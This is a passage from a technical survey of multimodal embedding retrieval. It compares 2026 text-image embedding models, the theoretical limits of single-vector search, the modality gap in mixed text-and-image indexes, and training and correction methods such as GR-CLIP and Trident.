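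Text-embedding models often got this wrong, and on one set of mostly numerical tables they failed every time. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* found a trade-off in follow-up tests. GritLM, a text-embedding model, had the best score for finding tables, 0.67 out of 1, but chose the right copy only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. HyTrel, which is built for tables, chose correctly 93% of the time but scored 0.01 for finding tables from a question. A text embedding can therefore find a table on the right subject without reliably recording which value belongs to which row. The retriever should return the original table, or at least the cells with their headings, so that the answering model can check which value belongs where.

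Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked 13 of them to match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with one of two answers, such as a 20% stake or a 5% stake. The models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than guessing with four-digit whole numbers. A search for "sales above £5,000" would probably return rows about sales largely regardless of the amount.

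Better number embeddings would help, but they aren't necessary if the retriever can pass the comparison to a database. Each table's entry in the shared index would need to include the column types, units, some example values and a link to the stored table. The retriever could then find the sales spreadsheet from its description, and a SQL query could apply the £5,000 test or calculate the northern total.

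## One embedding model for text, images and documents

A unified retriever, one model for every kind of content, would index Calder's sentence about Port Ellery as text, the passenger chart as a picture and the sales spreadsheet as a description of its columns. To replace separate searches, the model would have to:

- accept text, an image or both together, as the question or as the document. An engineer might photograph a damaged valve and type "Which manual covers this part?"
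- follow an instruction about what the person wants. The same photograph could be a search for the manual or for other pictures of the valve.
- search text about as well as a text-only model does.
- preserve small details, such as which of two bars is taller.
- give scores that mean the same for text and images. Otherwise a mediocre paragraph can outrank the right chart.

Comparable scores are hard to achieve (see "Ranking text and images in a single list"). In *MultiHaystack* (2026), the retriever MM-Embed had a recall@5 above 75% on documents alone but only 57.3% on a mixture of documents, images and videos.

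### Three designs

The oldest design has separate encoders for text and images, as in CLIP. Mistral's Clipstral, released on 30 November 2026, still works this way. *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision encoder that turns each block of 28 by 28 pixels into a token, which is a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the encoder keeps the largest number found in any token. A final layer converts the result into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The text encoder produces an embedding of the same size from the last token of the text. Training uses InfoNCE, as CLIP's did, on about 150,000 pairs at a time.

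The two encoders work separately. For the engineer's question about the valve, Clipstral would produce one embedding for the photograph and another for the words, and other software would have to combine them. The words "this part" therefore could not influence how the model processes the photograph.

A VLM avoids this problem by processing text and images in one sequence. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding, from Li and colleagues at Alibaba, the sequence starts with an instruction, followed by text, images or video in any combination, and then a special end token. Each token can draw on everything before it, so the end token can draw on the whole input. The model's internal values at that token are the embedding, which has 2,048 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter version and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Contrastive training then adapts the model, which was built to generate words, to produce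 embeddings that are useful for search. This training also changes how the model embeds text, which may make text search worse.

The remaining design protects text search by starting from a finished text embedding model and never changing it. Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, add a vision encoder and a small network, called a projector, that converts the encoder's output into a form the text model accepts. Another model writes a detailed caption for each training image, and the frozen text model embeds the caption. The image then passes through the vision encoder, the projector and the same text model. Training adjusts the projector, and later small parts of the vision encoder, to bring the two embeddings together. One part of the loss is

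$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=1-s\cdot t$$

where $s$ is the embedding of the image and $t$ is the embedding of its caption. Both have length 1, so $s\cdot t$ is their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. A contrastive loss also pushes the image away from other captions.

Freezing the text model lets a team that already uses it add images to its index without embedding all its text again. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) extends the idea to audio, which it adds to Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B without changing that model's text, image or video embeddings.

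The captions are a weak point. If they usually describe the overall trend in a chart and omit the quarter in which two bars swap places, training does little to teach the model to record the swap. Kurpath and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not fully represent visual patterns that are hard to put into words. When they replaced the captions that came with their datasets with more detailed ones, the score on document pages rose from 42.2 to 47.0. The detailed captions averaged 654 words for documents and 126 for other images, according to their project page.

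They also tested what happens when training can adjust the text model through small additions to its layers:

| Task | 0.9B, frozen | 0.9B, adjusted | 2.3B, frozen | 2.3B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.6 | 46.4 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Images | 26.2 | 30.0 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Video | 18.8 | 24.5 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Document pages | 47.0 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Adjusting the text model improved the smaller model's scores on everything except text. It improved none of the larger model's scores, and those for speech and other audio fell by 10.5 and 8.4 points. The larger model had less to gain because it started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which Alibaba had already trained on images. Freezing the text model is therefore harder to justify when the starting model has only processed text, unless text search matters most or re-embedding the collection would be expensive.

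### Instructions, hard negatives and shorter embeddings

Li and colleagues pair each of their training datasets with an instruction that defines what counts as relevant, so the same photograph can have different correct matches under different instructions. The default instruction is "Represent the user's input." In Mistral's comparison, instructions written for the task raised the image-retrieval score of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B from 74.4% to 77.5%. Changing the instruction for documents means embedding the collection again, but changing the one for questions does not.

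Hard negatives are wrong results that closely resemble correct ones, and an encoder learns most from them. To find them, Li and colleagues searched their training collections with an existing embedding model and took the top results as candidates. They discarded any question for which no correct document scored well. They kept a wrong document as a hard negative only if its score was below, or only slightly above, the average score of the correct documents, which helps exclude correct documents that were never labelled as such. They also had a VLM write plausible wrong answers to questions about images.

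Kurpath and colleagues looked for new hard negatives throughout training, as the model improved. Searching for them among both captions and media raised the average score on non-text tasks from 31.5 to 34.0. Searching only one of the two made no clear difference, and document scores barely changed in any version. Their results suggest that, for documents, effort is better put into captions than into finding hard negatives.

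Developers disagree about which other comparisons help. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) also push questions away from other questions, and documents away from other documents, to stop the two groups from settling in separate regions. Li and colleagues used similar comparisons in early training but dropped them later because the model did better on high-quality data without them.

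Most of these models also produce embeddings that a team can shorten, as EVIE does (see "Searching images of pages"). The training method, Matryoshka Representation Learning, calculates the loss on the full embedding and again on its first 512, 256 or 128 numbers.

Shortening embeddings lowers scores more on document pages than on photographs. EmbeddingGemma 2 normally produces 768 numbers per embedding. With 256, its score falls from 57.3 to 55.5 on image tasks and from 67.8 to 62.6 on document pages. With 128, the document score falls to 49.5. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) shows the same pattern in a larger model, whose shortest embeddings score 1.7 points lower than its full-length ones on images and 7.0 points lower on documents. A team that tests only on photographs could therefore choose an embedding that is too short for its documents.

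### From UniIR to MMEB

UniIR, from 2023, trained CLIP-style encoders to follow written instructions across eight kinds of retrieval task. In 2024, MM-Embed, VLM2Vec and Alibaba's GME turned VLMs into embedding models instead. Among the 2-billion-parameter versions, VLM2Vec did better on photographs and GME did much better on document pages. *e5-omni* (2026) reports the same difference between the larger versions.

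The usual test for these models is MMEB, which VLM2Vec introduced. Its second version, MMEB-V2, has 36 image tasks, 18 video tasks and 24 document tasks. The image and video scores are the percentage of questions for which the top result is correct, and the document scores are nDCG@5. The overall score is the average across all 78 tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Images | Video | Documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
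| VLM2Vec | 2B | 59.7 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 47.7 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 2B | 64.9 | 34.6 | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| GME | 2B | 51.9 | 33.6 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 2B | 75.0 | 61.9 | 79.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 8B | 80.1 | 67.1 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.44B | 57.3 | 50.7 | 67.8 | 59.0 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano | 0.99B | 31.6 | 30.7 | 71.3 | 43.6 |

The overall score is a poor guide to document search. GME scores 7.6 points higher than VLM2Vec-V2 on documents but lower overall. Many of the tasks also aren't searches in the ordinary sense. In a classification task, the query is a photograph and the model picks from labels such as "dog" and "ferry". In a question-answering task, the model picks from candidate answers. Only 44 of the 78 tasks involve finding images, videos, moments within a video or document pages.

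The scores also come from two sets of tests with different settings. Li and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 visual tokens per image, while Schechter Vera and colleagues allowed EmbeddingGemma 2 only 280. MMEB-V2 has no text-only tasks, so testing whether a model still searches text well requires a separate benchmark.

### The models of 2026

**Qwen3-VL-Embedding** had the highest MMEB-V2 score of any model when Alibaba released it in January. The last stage of its training shows how hard it is to make one model good at every task. Li and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version to imitate a reranker's scores, which raised its score on the document tasks of ViDoRe V2 from 58.8 to 72.4 but lowered its image classification score from 71.2 to 61.8. They then merged the versions from before and after this stage, and the merged model scored 65.3 on ViDoRe V2 and 70.3 on classification.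 They released the merged model, but a team that searches only documents would have been better off with the version trained to imitate the reranker, before the merge.

The 8-billion-parameter version scores 67.9 on a multilingual text benchmark, compared with 70.6 for Alibaba's text-only model of the same size. On the benchmark's retrieval tasks, the gap narrows to 1.5 points (69.4 against 70.9). That seems a small loss for a search system that can also handle images.

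**Gemini Embedding 2** is a Google embedding model that teams can use only through Google's service. Google's file-search product offers it for images. The paper *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes a single embedding space for text, images, video, audio, documents and any combination of them. Google hasn't disclosed the model's size.

Google released **EmbeddingGemma 2** in October with public weights. It has 744 million parameters, but a team that doesn't need audio can load only 439 million of them. In the first two stages of training, the model learned mainly to reproduce the embeddings of a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2. The last stage used contrastive training instead. In a test on an intermediate version, this stage raised the MMEB-V2 score from 52.3 to 55.5, while an equivalent amount of extra training to reproduce the larger model's embeddings added nothing. The whole gain came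 from images and video, and document scores hardly changed.

EmbeddingGemma 2 scored about the same as its text-only predecessor on multilingual text (61.4 against 61.2) and slightly lower on English (68.5 against 69.7). *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports a slightly higher average over eight benchmarks for EmbeddingGemma 2 than for Granite's own single embeddings (0.606 against 0.601), even though Granite's take more computation per page.

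**jina-embeddings-v5-omni** freezes more of the model than Omni-Embed-Mini does. Hönicke, Günther and colleagues (2026) call the approach "locked aligned towers" in *jina-embeddings-v5-omni*. According to Elastic, which publishes the model, training changed only about 0.35% of the weights, mostly in the projectors, and left every encoder unchanged. Jina AI lists about 1.74 billion parameters and 1,024 numbers per embedding for the small version, which has the same text encoder as Jina's text-only model.

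Schechter Vera and colleagues argue that freezing a text model limits how well it can understand images. The nano version's results only partly support this. It scores far below EmbeddingGemma 2 on photographs (31.6 against 57.3), but above it on document pages (71.3 against 67.8) and multilingual text (65.5 against 61.4). Pages that are mostly words may be easier for a text model to represent than photographs. With more visual tokens, EmbeddingGemma 2 would probably close some of the gap on documents. For an archive of reports, the frozen model is a reasonable choice despite its low overall score.

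Schechter Vera and colleagues have better evidence against freezing the vision encoder. When they trained it with the rest of the model, the image score rose from 44.4 to 50.1 and the document score from 60.6 to 62.3. They also point out that software can translate embeddings from one model's space to another's, which weakens the argument for freezing a model just to keep an old index.

**Omni-Embed-Mini**, also from October, comes in two sizes. The 0.9-billion-parameter version scores 49.6 on eight English text-retrieval tasks, and training on other media can't lower that score because the text weights never change. It scores only 26.3 on images. Kurpath and colleagues attribute this to its small vision encoder, since the 2.3-billion-parameter version scores 64.8. But the larger version also uses a model that Alibaba had already trained for image search, which may also explain the difference.

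For the same reason, the larger version's result is weak evidence for the frozen-text design. The larger version averages 51.4 over six kinds of content, ahead of Gemini Embedding 2's 49.5. But Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the model inside it, scores slightly higher on images, video and documents when used alone. Omni-Embed-Mini adds the ability to handle speech and other audio.

**Clipstral** has 1.24 billion parameters and public weights. Tomasini and colleagues compared it with 13 other open models of up to 4 billion parameters, and it was the best at finding images and videos. Its top result was correct for 80.2% of image-retrieval queries on average, compared with 77.5% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B and 75.8% for EmbeddingGemma 2. Most of its lead over EmbeddingGemma 2 comes from one dataset of news photographs. Without that dataset, Clipstral scores 78.8% and EmbeddingGemma 2, which is about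 a third of the size, scores 78.7%.

Clipstral handles long captions and languages other than English well, so it suits a large photo or video library. It isn't yet a unified retriever for RAG. Tomasini and colleagues note that it doesn't support documents or inputs that combine text and images.

### Small details in large images

To test whether embeddings preserve small details, Tomasini and colleagues built V\*-classification from 191 photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each photograph has one correct caption and one to three wrong ones, all identical except for one small detail. In their example, a view of the Seine in Paris, the statues on a distant bridge are golden in the correct caption and white in the wrong one. The model embeds the photograph and the captions, and its choice is the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

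Guessing would give 36.0% correct. On the full images, every model scored within 10 points of that:

| | Full image | Crop around the detail |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Clipstral | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| PE-Core-L | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Guessing | 36.0% | 36.0% |

Clipstral's 40.3% was measured on only 191 images, so it has a margin of error of about 7 points and may be no better than guessing. Some of the other low scores are due to truncated captions. PE-Core-L, a model from Meta, accepts only 32 tokens of text, and cutting the caption short can remove the detail being tested. Clipstral, EmbeddingGemma 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding process the whole caption, so truncation doesn't explain their results.

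The models received the photographs at nearly full resolution, so the details were present in the input. Clipstral divides an average-sized image into about 4,500 tokens and then reduces them to one embedding, which has to represent the few tokens about statues along with everything else in the scene. Cropping removes most of the other content and raises Clipstral's score by 27 points. But people still do far better than Clipstral on the crops, so the other content can't be the whole problem.

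Resolution matters too, especially for documents. An intermediate version of EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 51.6 on document pages with 70 visual tokens per image, 63.4 with 280 and 67.6 with 560. Its image score stopped improving at 280. More tokens give the model more of a page's small text, but it still has to compress the whole page into 768 numbers.

V\*-classification uses photographs, so it doesn't measure how well these models embed charts. But it suggests that an embedding of Calder's page 23 could record "passengers by quarter" and lose the third-quarter bars. Indexing both the whole page and the chart by itself may help, and many parsers already draw a box around each figure.

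### What one embedding can't represent

A single embedding also limits which combinations of documents a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if every possible set of k documents has to be the top k for some question. They proved that

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

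- $d$ is the number of numbers in each embedding.
- $n$ is the number of documents in the collection.
- $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents.
- $\gamma$ is half the required gap between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it.

The proof treats the embeddings as points in space. Two questions with different correct sets need embeddings at least 2γ apart, or the wrong documents would rank first for one of them. Balls of radius γ around these embeddings therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

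The 120 pages of the Calder report form 7,140 possible pairs. If γ is 0.1, the formula gives 8.87/2.40 = 3.7, so the embedding needs at least four numbers. A collection of a million documents needs at least 52 numbers for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The embeddings in this section have between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so the theorem by itself does not prevent them from returning ten pages.

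The real requirement is higher than the formula's minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the correct answers, without using an encoder. To retrieve every possible pair from 100 documents, an embedding needs at least four numbers by the formula, but with this method it needed more than 18.

They also built a dataset, LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct answers, all drawn from the same 46 descriptions, which are paired in nearly every possible way. The single-vector models of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the correct descriptions in their first 100 results. Even when the models searched only those 46 descriptions, they couldn't reliably put both answers in the top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46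 descriptions.

Embedding size can't be the main reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly, 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the 46 descriptions, while the models they tested had at least 1,024. Training on similar questions barely helped, so unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain much either. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the size needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. LIMIT is better evidence that current models use their embeddings poorly than that the embeddings are too small.

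BM25, a keyword search method, scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT because the descriptions repeat the words of the questions. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the 46-description version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

Weller and colleagues tested only text. Their theorem applies equally to images because it depends only on the geometry of the embeddings. The LIMIT scores, however, are specific to text, and an image retriever might do better or worse on an equivalent set of photographs.

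Late interaction, which keeps many embeddings per item, did much better on LIMIT but didn't solve it. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier work had left open whether one long embedding could replace many short ones. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed collections for which no single embedding of practical length can. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, a single embedding has to grow exponentially, while a set of embeddings grows only polynomially. These cases are deliberately difficult, and ordinary questions may rarely resemble them.

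On real page images, a single embedding is much worse at choosing the best page than at finding a set of candidates. In *Hybrid-Vector Retrieval for Visually Rich Documents* (2025), single-vector search trailed late interaction by 22.5% on recall@1 but by 0.63% on recall@200. A team with a unified retriever can therefore use it to collect about 200 candidates and then reorder them with a reranker.

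## Ranking text and images in a single list

A single search over text and images works only if a score of 0.5 indicates the same relevance for both. In many shared embedding spaces it doesn't, because text embeddings cluster in one region and image embeddings in another, a separation researchers call the modality gap. A typed question is embedded near the texts, so texts tend to score higher than images even when the texts don't answer it.

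Suppose someone asks in which quarter Calder's northern routes were busier, and the index holds some pages as images and others as text. The image of page 23, which contains the passenger chart, scores 0.42. A paragraph about directors' pay scores 0.48 and ranks above it. But for this question the average image scores 0.25 and the average text scores 0.40. Subtracting those averages leaves the chart with 0.17 and the paragraph with 0.08, so the chart now ranks first.

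The gap does no harm when the index holds only images, because it lowers every score by roughly the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. A model can therefore do very well on benchmarks that search one kind of item at a time and still rank a mixed corpus badly.

Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, put 2,500 photographs and their 2,500 captions into one index and used the items themselves as queries. With CLIP, photographs mostly retrieved photographs and captions mostly retrieved captions. The best-ranked item of the other kind came 732nd on average for one type of query and 2,474th for the other. With LLM2CLIP, which uses a language model as its text encoder, the average ranks were 133 and 96, much better but still far below the results a person would read.

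### Replacing text with screenshots

Photographs and captions don't contain the same information, so part of the difference could come from their content. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by replacing a random share of the documents in medical and scientific text collections with screenshots of the same words, then searching the mixed collections with CLIP. (This Stanford group is not the Li and colleagues who built Qwen3-VL-Embedding.)

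CLIP's nDCG@10 was 0.22 when all the documents were text. The score fell as screenshots replaced text, reaching 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, but rose to 0.36 when all of them were. CLIP could evidently search the screenshots. It scored higher on them than on text, probably because it was trained to match text with images, never text with text.

Enough texts remained at 99% to fill the first ten places for any question, which explains the collapse. Even the smaller of the two collections, with 3,633 documents, still had about 36 texts. Li and colleagues checked this explanation with a simulation in which every screenshot scored zero and so ranked below the texts. The simulated curve closely matched CLIP's real one.

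### Subtracting the averages

Their correction, GR-CLIP (short for "gap-removed"), moves the text and image clusters on top of each other:

$$s'(q,d)=\cos\left(q-\bar q,\; d-\bar d_m\right)$$

- $q$ and $d$ are the embeddings of the question and the document.
- $\bar q$ is the average embedding of a sample of questions.
- $\bar d_m$ is the average embedding of a sample of documents of the same modality as $d$, either text or image.
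- $s'$ is the corrected score.

This is close to what the Calder example did with scores. The average dot product between a question and a set of images equals the dot product between the question and the images' average embedding. Subtracting that average from every image's embedding therefore subtracts the question's average image score from every image's score. GR-CLIP also centres the questions and recalculates the cosine, so its scores change in other ways too.

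The averages come from about 10,000 questions, 10,000 texts and 10,000 images, all from training data rather than the test collections. Questions need their own average because they are shorter than documents, and one dataset with very short questions needed a separate one. Taking the averages from the collection being searched would be simpler but could erase real differences. If all of Calder's pictures showed ferries and all its texts were about tax, the pictures should score higher on average for a question about ferries.

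Li and colleagues tested the correction on MixBench, four collections of photographs and descriptions in which a document can be an image, a text or both. It raised average nDCG@10 from 0.41 to 0.67 for Google's SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For the query "List of Jews in sports, Nate Ebner", which joins the title of a Wikipedia page to the caption of a photograph, the correct result was the photograph. CLIP's first five results were all texts, including a list of Buick cars and a sentence about a village in Kerala. GR-CLIP ranked the photograph first with a score of 0.34, and the next result scored 0.18.

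Independent evidence also supports the geometric explanation. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction in the embedding space accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text in CLIP and SigLIP models. They then searched mixed collections in which only an item of a different modality from the query counted as correct, and average nDCG@10 was 0.0002. Deleting that direction from every embedding raised it to 0.216, while deleting random directions had no effect. Subtracting each modality's full average embedding, as GR-CLIP does, raised it to 0.242.

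In ordinary searches, where all candidates have the same modality, deleting the direction lowered average recall by 7.1 points, while subtracting the averages lowered it by only 1.4. Subtracting the averages also doesn't fully remove the difference between text and image embeddings, which Sharma and Saxena could still tell apart in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) similarly concludes that the difference in averages explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch.

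### Retrievers built on vision-language models

Voyage AI's *Multimodal Embeddings*, the documentation for a commercial embedding service, claims that processing text and images in one network eliminates the bias. Research on other single-network models gives reasons to doubt this.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *MM-Embed* that a retriever built on a vision-language model tended to return relevant text even when the instruction asked for an image. They retrained it with hard negatives of the wrong modality, meaning texts that had outranked the correct image. After retraining, they found no more such texts among the first 50 results for the training questions. This teaches the model to return whichever modality the instruction requests, but a person asking about Calder's northern routes doesn't know whether the answer is in a chart or a sentence. MM-Embed still lost accuracy on a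 mixed collection, as *MultiHaystack* showed.

Averages over all questions can hide poor image retrieval. In *MiMIC* (2026), a version of the VISTA retriever searching a mixed collection had a recall@20 of 82.9 when the evidence was text and 5.1 when it was an image. The MiMIC model scored 80.2 and 59.4 on the same tests. If 90% of a team's questions depended on text and the rest on images, VISTA's overall recall would be 75.1, and the team might not notice that image search was failing.

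### Changing the mix of text and images

*Chaos in the Text* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test so far of what it terms modality preference, a retriever's tendency to score one modality higher regardless of relevance. It covers nine retrievers, some CLIP-style and some built on VLMs.

The main experiment used collections of charts and slides. For each image, a large VLM wrote a detailed description and a short summary. Sun and colleagues then indexed each document as the image, the description, or a fused document combining the image and summary. They varied the proportions of these three forms while keeping the number of documents and their subjects the same.

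Scores followed a V shape, much as in the screenshot experiment. They were high when every document was an image, fell as descriptions replaced images, and recovered as the collection approached all text. For SigLIP 2 and VisRAG, even a small share of the other modality caused a sharp drop. With fused documents, scores didn't follow a V, and mixing text and images lowered them less.

A second experiment started with the original images and added irrelevant material from Wikipedia, either text passages or images. Irrelevant text lowered the scores much more than the same number of irrelevant images did. A larger collection alone can't explain that difference, but the content of the additions might explain some of it, because a chart may be easier to distinguish from a Wikipedia photograph than from a passage full of facts and figures. Screenshots of the same passages would have made a fairer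 comparison.

Sun and colleagues also counted how often an irrelevant text outscored the correct document. For jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, this happened on 53.2% of questions when the correct document was an image and 12.8% when it was a text. For UniME, another VLM-based retriever, the shares were 52.6% and 18.8%.

They then combined six document benchmarks into one mixed pool. These are the average nDCG@10 scores on the original collections, which contain only images, and on the pool:

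| Model | Original collections | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 with GR-CLIP | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| UniME-Phi3.5-V-4.2B | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored highest of these models on the original collections, 16 points ahead of UniME, but it scored 10 points below UniME on the mixed pool. A team that chose a model by single-modality benchmark scores could easily choose the wrong one for a mixed archive.

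However, the 36-point fall is a poor measure of modality preference, because merging six collections also adds many competing documents for each question, including similar charts and slides from the other five collections. The first two experiments don't merge collections, so they are better evidence. The first also keeps the number of documents constant.

The size of the effect also depends on the material. On four collections of photographs, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored higher on the mixed pool (74.4) than on the original images (70.5). Sun and colleagues suggest that a typed question is easier to match with a written description of a photograph than with the photograph itself. That advantage can hide any harm from modality preference, so for photographs it makes more sense to compare models on the same mixed pool than to compare each model's two scores.

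### Why training doesn't fix the scores

Contrastive training can teach a model to rank images correctly and to rank texts correctly without making their scores comparable. Suppose each question's loss includes candidates of only one modality, and every score for that modality rises by the same amount $c$. The probability of the correct document becomes

$$\frac{e^{(s^{+}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{(s_d+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_{d}e^{s_d/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{s_d/\tau}}$$

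Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct document, $s_d$ is the score of candidate $d$, the sum covers all candidates including the correct one, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The factor $e^{c/\tau}$ cancels, so the loss is the same whether the right and wrong images score 0.42 and 0.22 or 0.82 and 0.62, and training doesn't favor either pair. But if a mixed corpus also contains an irrelevant text that scores 0.48, that text ranks above both images in the first case and below both in the second.

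CLIP's training fits this description because it compares captions only with images and images only with captions. The derivation shows why training wouldn't correct an offset, but not where the offset comes from. Role and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes CLIP's gap to the combined effects of encoder initialisation and contrastive training.

In *Modality Curation*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever, UNITE, with a loss that ignores every candidate whose modality differs from the correct document's. They argue that text and image embeddings are distributed so differently that comparing them during training adds noise. Ignoring these candidates may improve ranking within each modality, but the loss then does nothing to limit an offset between modalities. Their tests of finding videos or images from text wouldn't reveal such an offset, because all the candidates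 in each test have the same modality.

### Trident

Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach with Trident, a training method that makes the modalities compete. Each training question has three correct answers: the image of a page, its description, and the fused version. All three share one loss with the wrong documents:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}\log p_m,\qquad p_m=\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

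The index $m$ runs over the three correct versions, and $j$ runs over those three plus all the wrong documents. Each $p_m$ is the probability assigned to correct version $m$.

Suppose the text version gets a probability of 0.6, the fused version 0.2, the image 0.1, and the wrong documents 0.1 in total. The loss is 1.47. If the three correct versions got 0.3 each, the wrong documents would still have 0.1, but the loss would be 1.20. The loss therefore falls when the correct versions have more equal probabilities, even if the model gets no better at rejecting wrong documents.

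The gradient, which determines how training changes each score, shows the same thing. For a correct version it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_m}=\frac{p_m-\tfrac13}{\tau}$$

Training lowers a score when this is positive and raises it when it is negative. In the example, the text's share is above one third, so its score falls, while the scores of the fused version and the image rise. An offset also no longer cancels, because adding $c$ to every image score takes probability away from the text and fused documents, which changes the loss. For each question, the loss pushes the offset towards the value at which all the images, correct and incorrect, together hold one third of the probability.

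Sun and colleagues trained Trident, a 2-billion-parameter VLM, this way on about 41,000 examples. It scored 80.5 on the original collections and 73.9 on the mixed pool, compared with 77.6 and 40.1 for Alibaba's embedding model of the same size. An irrelevant text outscored the correct document on 11.8% of questions when that document was an image and 10.4% when it was a text. Because Trident lost only 6.6 points on the mixed pool, the results suggest that merging the collections accounts for a small part of the other models' losses.

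Most of the improvement seems to come from the training data. When trained on the same three versions of each document but without the shared loss, the model scored 66.4 on the mixed pool, so the loss added 7.5 points. When Sun and colleagues applied Trident to Jina-CLIP-v2, a CLIP-style model, the shared loss added only 0.4. A team could get much of the benefit just by training its own retriever on several forms of every document.

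Trident's results may look better than they would in a real archive because the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, generated the descriptions for both training and testing. The text documents in the mixed pool therefore resemble those Trident was trained on, and contracts and memos written by people could be harder. Trident still performed well when the added text came from Wikipedia, which is some evidence that it can handle other kinds of text.

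Trident's training also treats every description as a correct answer, even one that omits the detail the question asks about. Forcing the three versions to have equal scores would make this worse. When Sun and colleagues added a loss that forced equal scores, retrieval got slightly worse. The aim should be to stop one modality from automatically ranking higher, since a chart may deserve a higher score than its description.

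### The dispute over the cause

Li and colleagues attribute the ranking errors to the geometry of the embedding space, while Sun and colleagues argue that they come from "a modality preference internal to the model". Their main evidence is that GR-CLIP's correction restores only part of the lost performance. It raised CLIP's score on the mixed pool from 9.2 to 36.0, still below the 47.9 CLIP scored on the original collections, and made the V shape shallower but didn't remove it.

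The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. All these retrievers calculate scores from the positions of embeddings, so any preference has to appear in the geometry somewhere. With embeddings of length 1, the difference between a question's average text score and its average image score is exactly

$$q\cdot(\bar d_{\text{text}}-\bar d_{\text{image}})$$

which is the gap between the two averages as measured from that question. What remains in dispute is whether moving the averages together is enough. The evidence from both sides says that it isn't, though for CLIP-style models it removes much of the problem.

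It is still unclear whether the geometric explanation holds for VLM-based retrievers. Sharma and Saxena studied only CLIP and SigLIP models, and Sun and colleagues applied GR-CLIP only to CLIP-style ones. Subtracting the averages from Qwen3-VL-Embedding's output would help test it. If the model's score on the mixed pool rose from 47 to, say, 70, the explanation would be much more convincing. *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) already provides some evidence of a gap in such models. It reports that items of the same modality tend to cluster in multimodal embedding models, and it combines three different kinds of model to reduce the bias.

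It also isn't clear that retrievers prefer text as such. Sun and colleagues used only typed questions in their retrieval tests, so their results can't distinguish a preference for text from a preference for the question's modality. In Role and colleagues' tests, CLIP favored the query's modality, because photographs used as queries brought up other photographs. An engineer who searches with a picture of a damaged valve may therefore see too many pictures and too few manuals.

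### Testing a mixed index

A team can test its retriever by changing the modality of the evidence and checking how its rank changes. The test needs about 100 real questions whose answers are in ordinary text, with the correct passage marked for each.

For each question, the team searches the mixed index twice, once with the passage stored as text and once with a screenshot of it instead, and changes nothing else. Screenshots suit this test better than photographs or charts because they keep the passage's wording. If the lease passage from page 14 ranks second as text and fortieth as a screenshot, a difference in relevance can't explain the gap.

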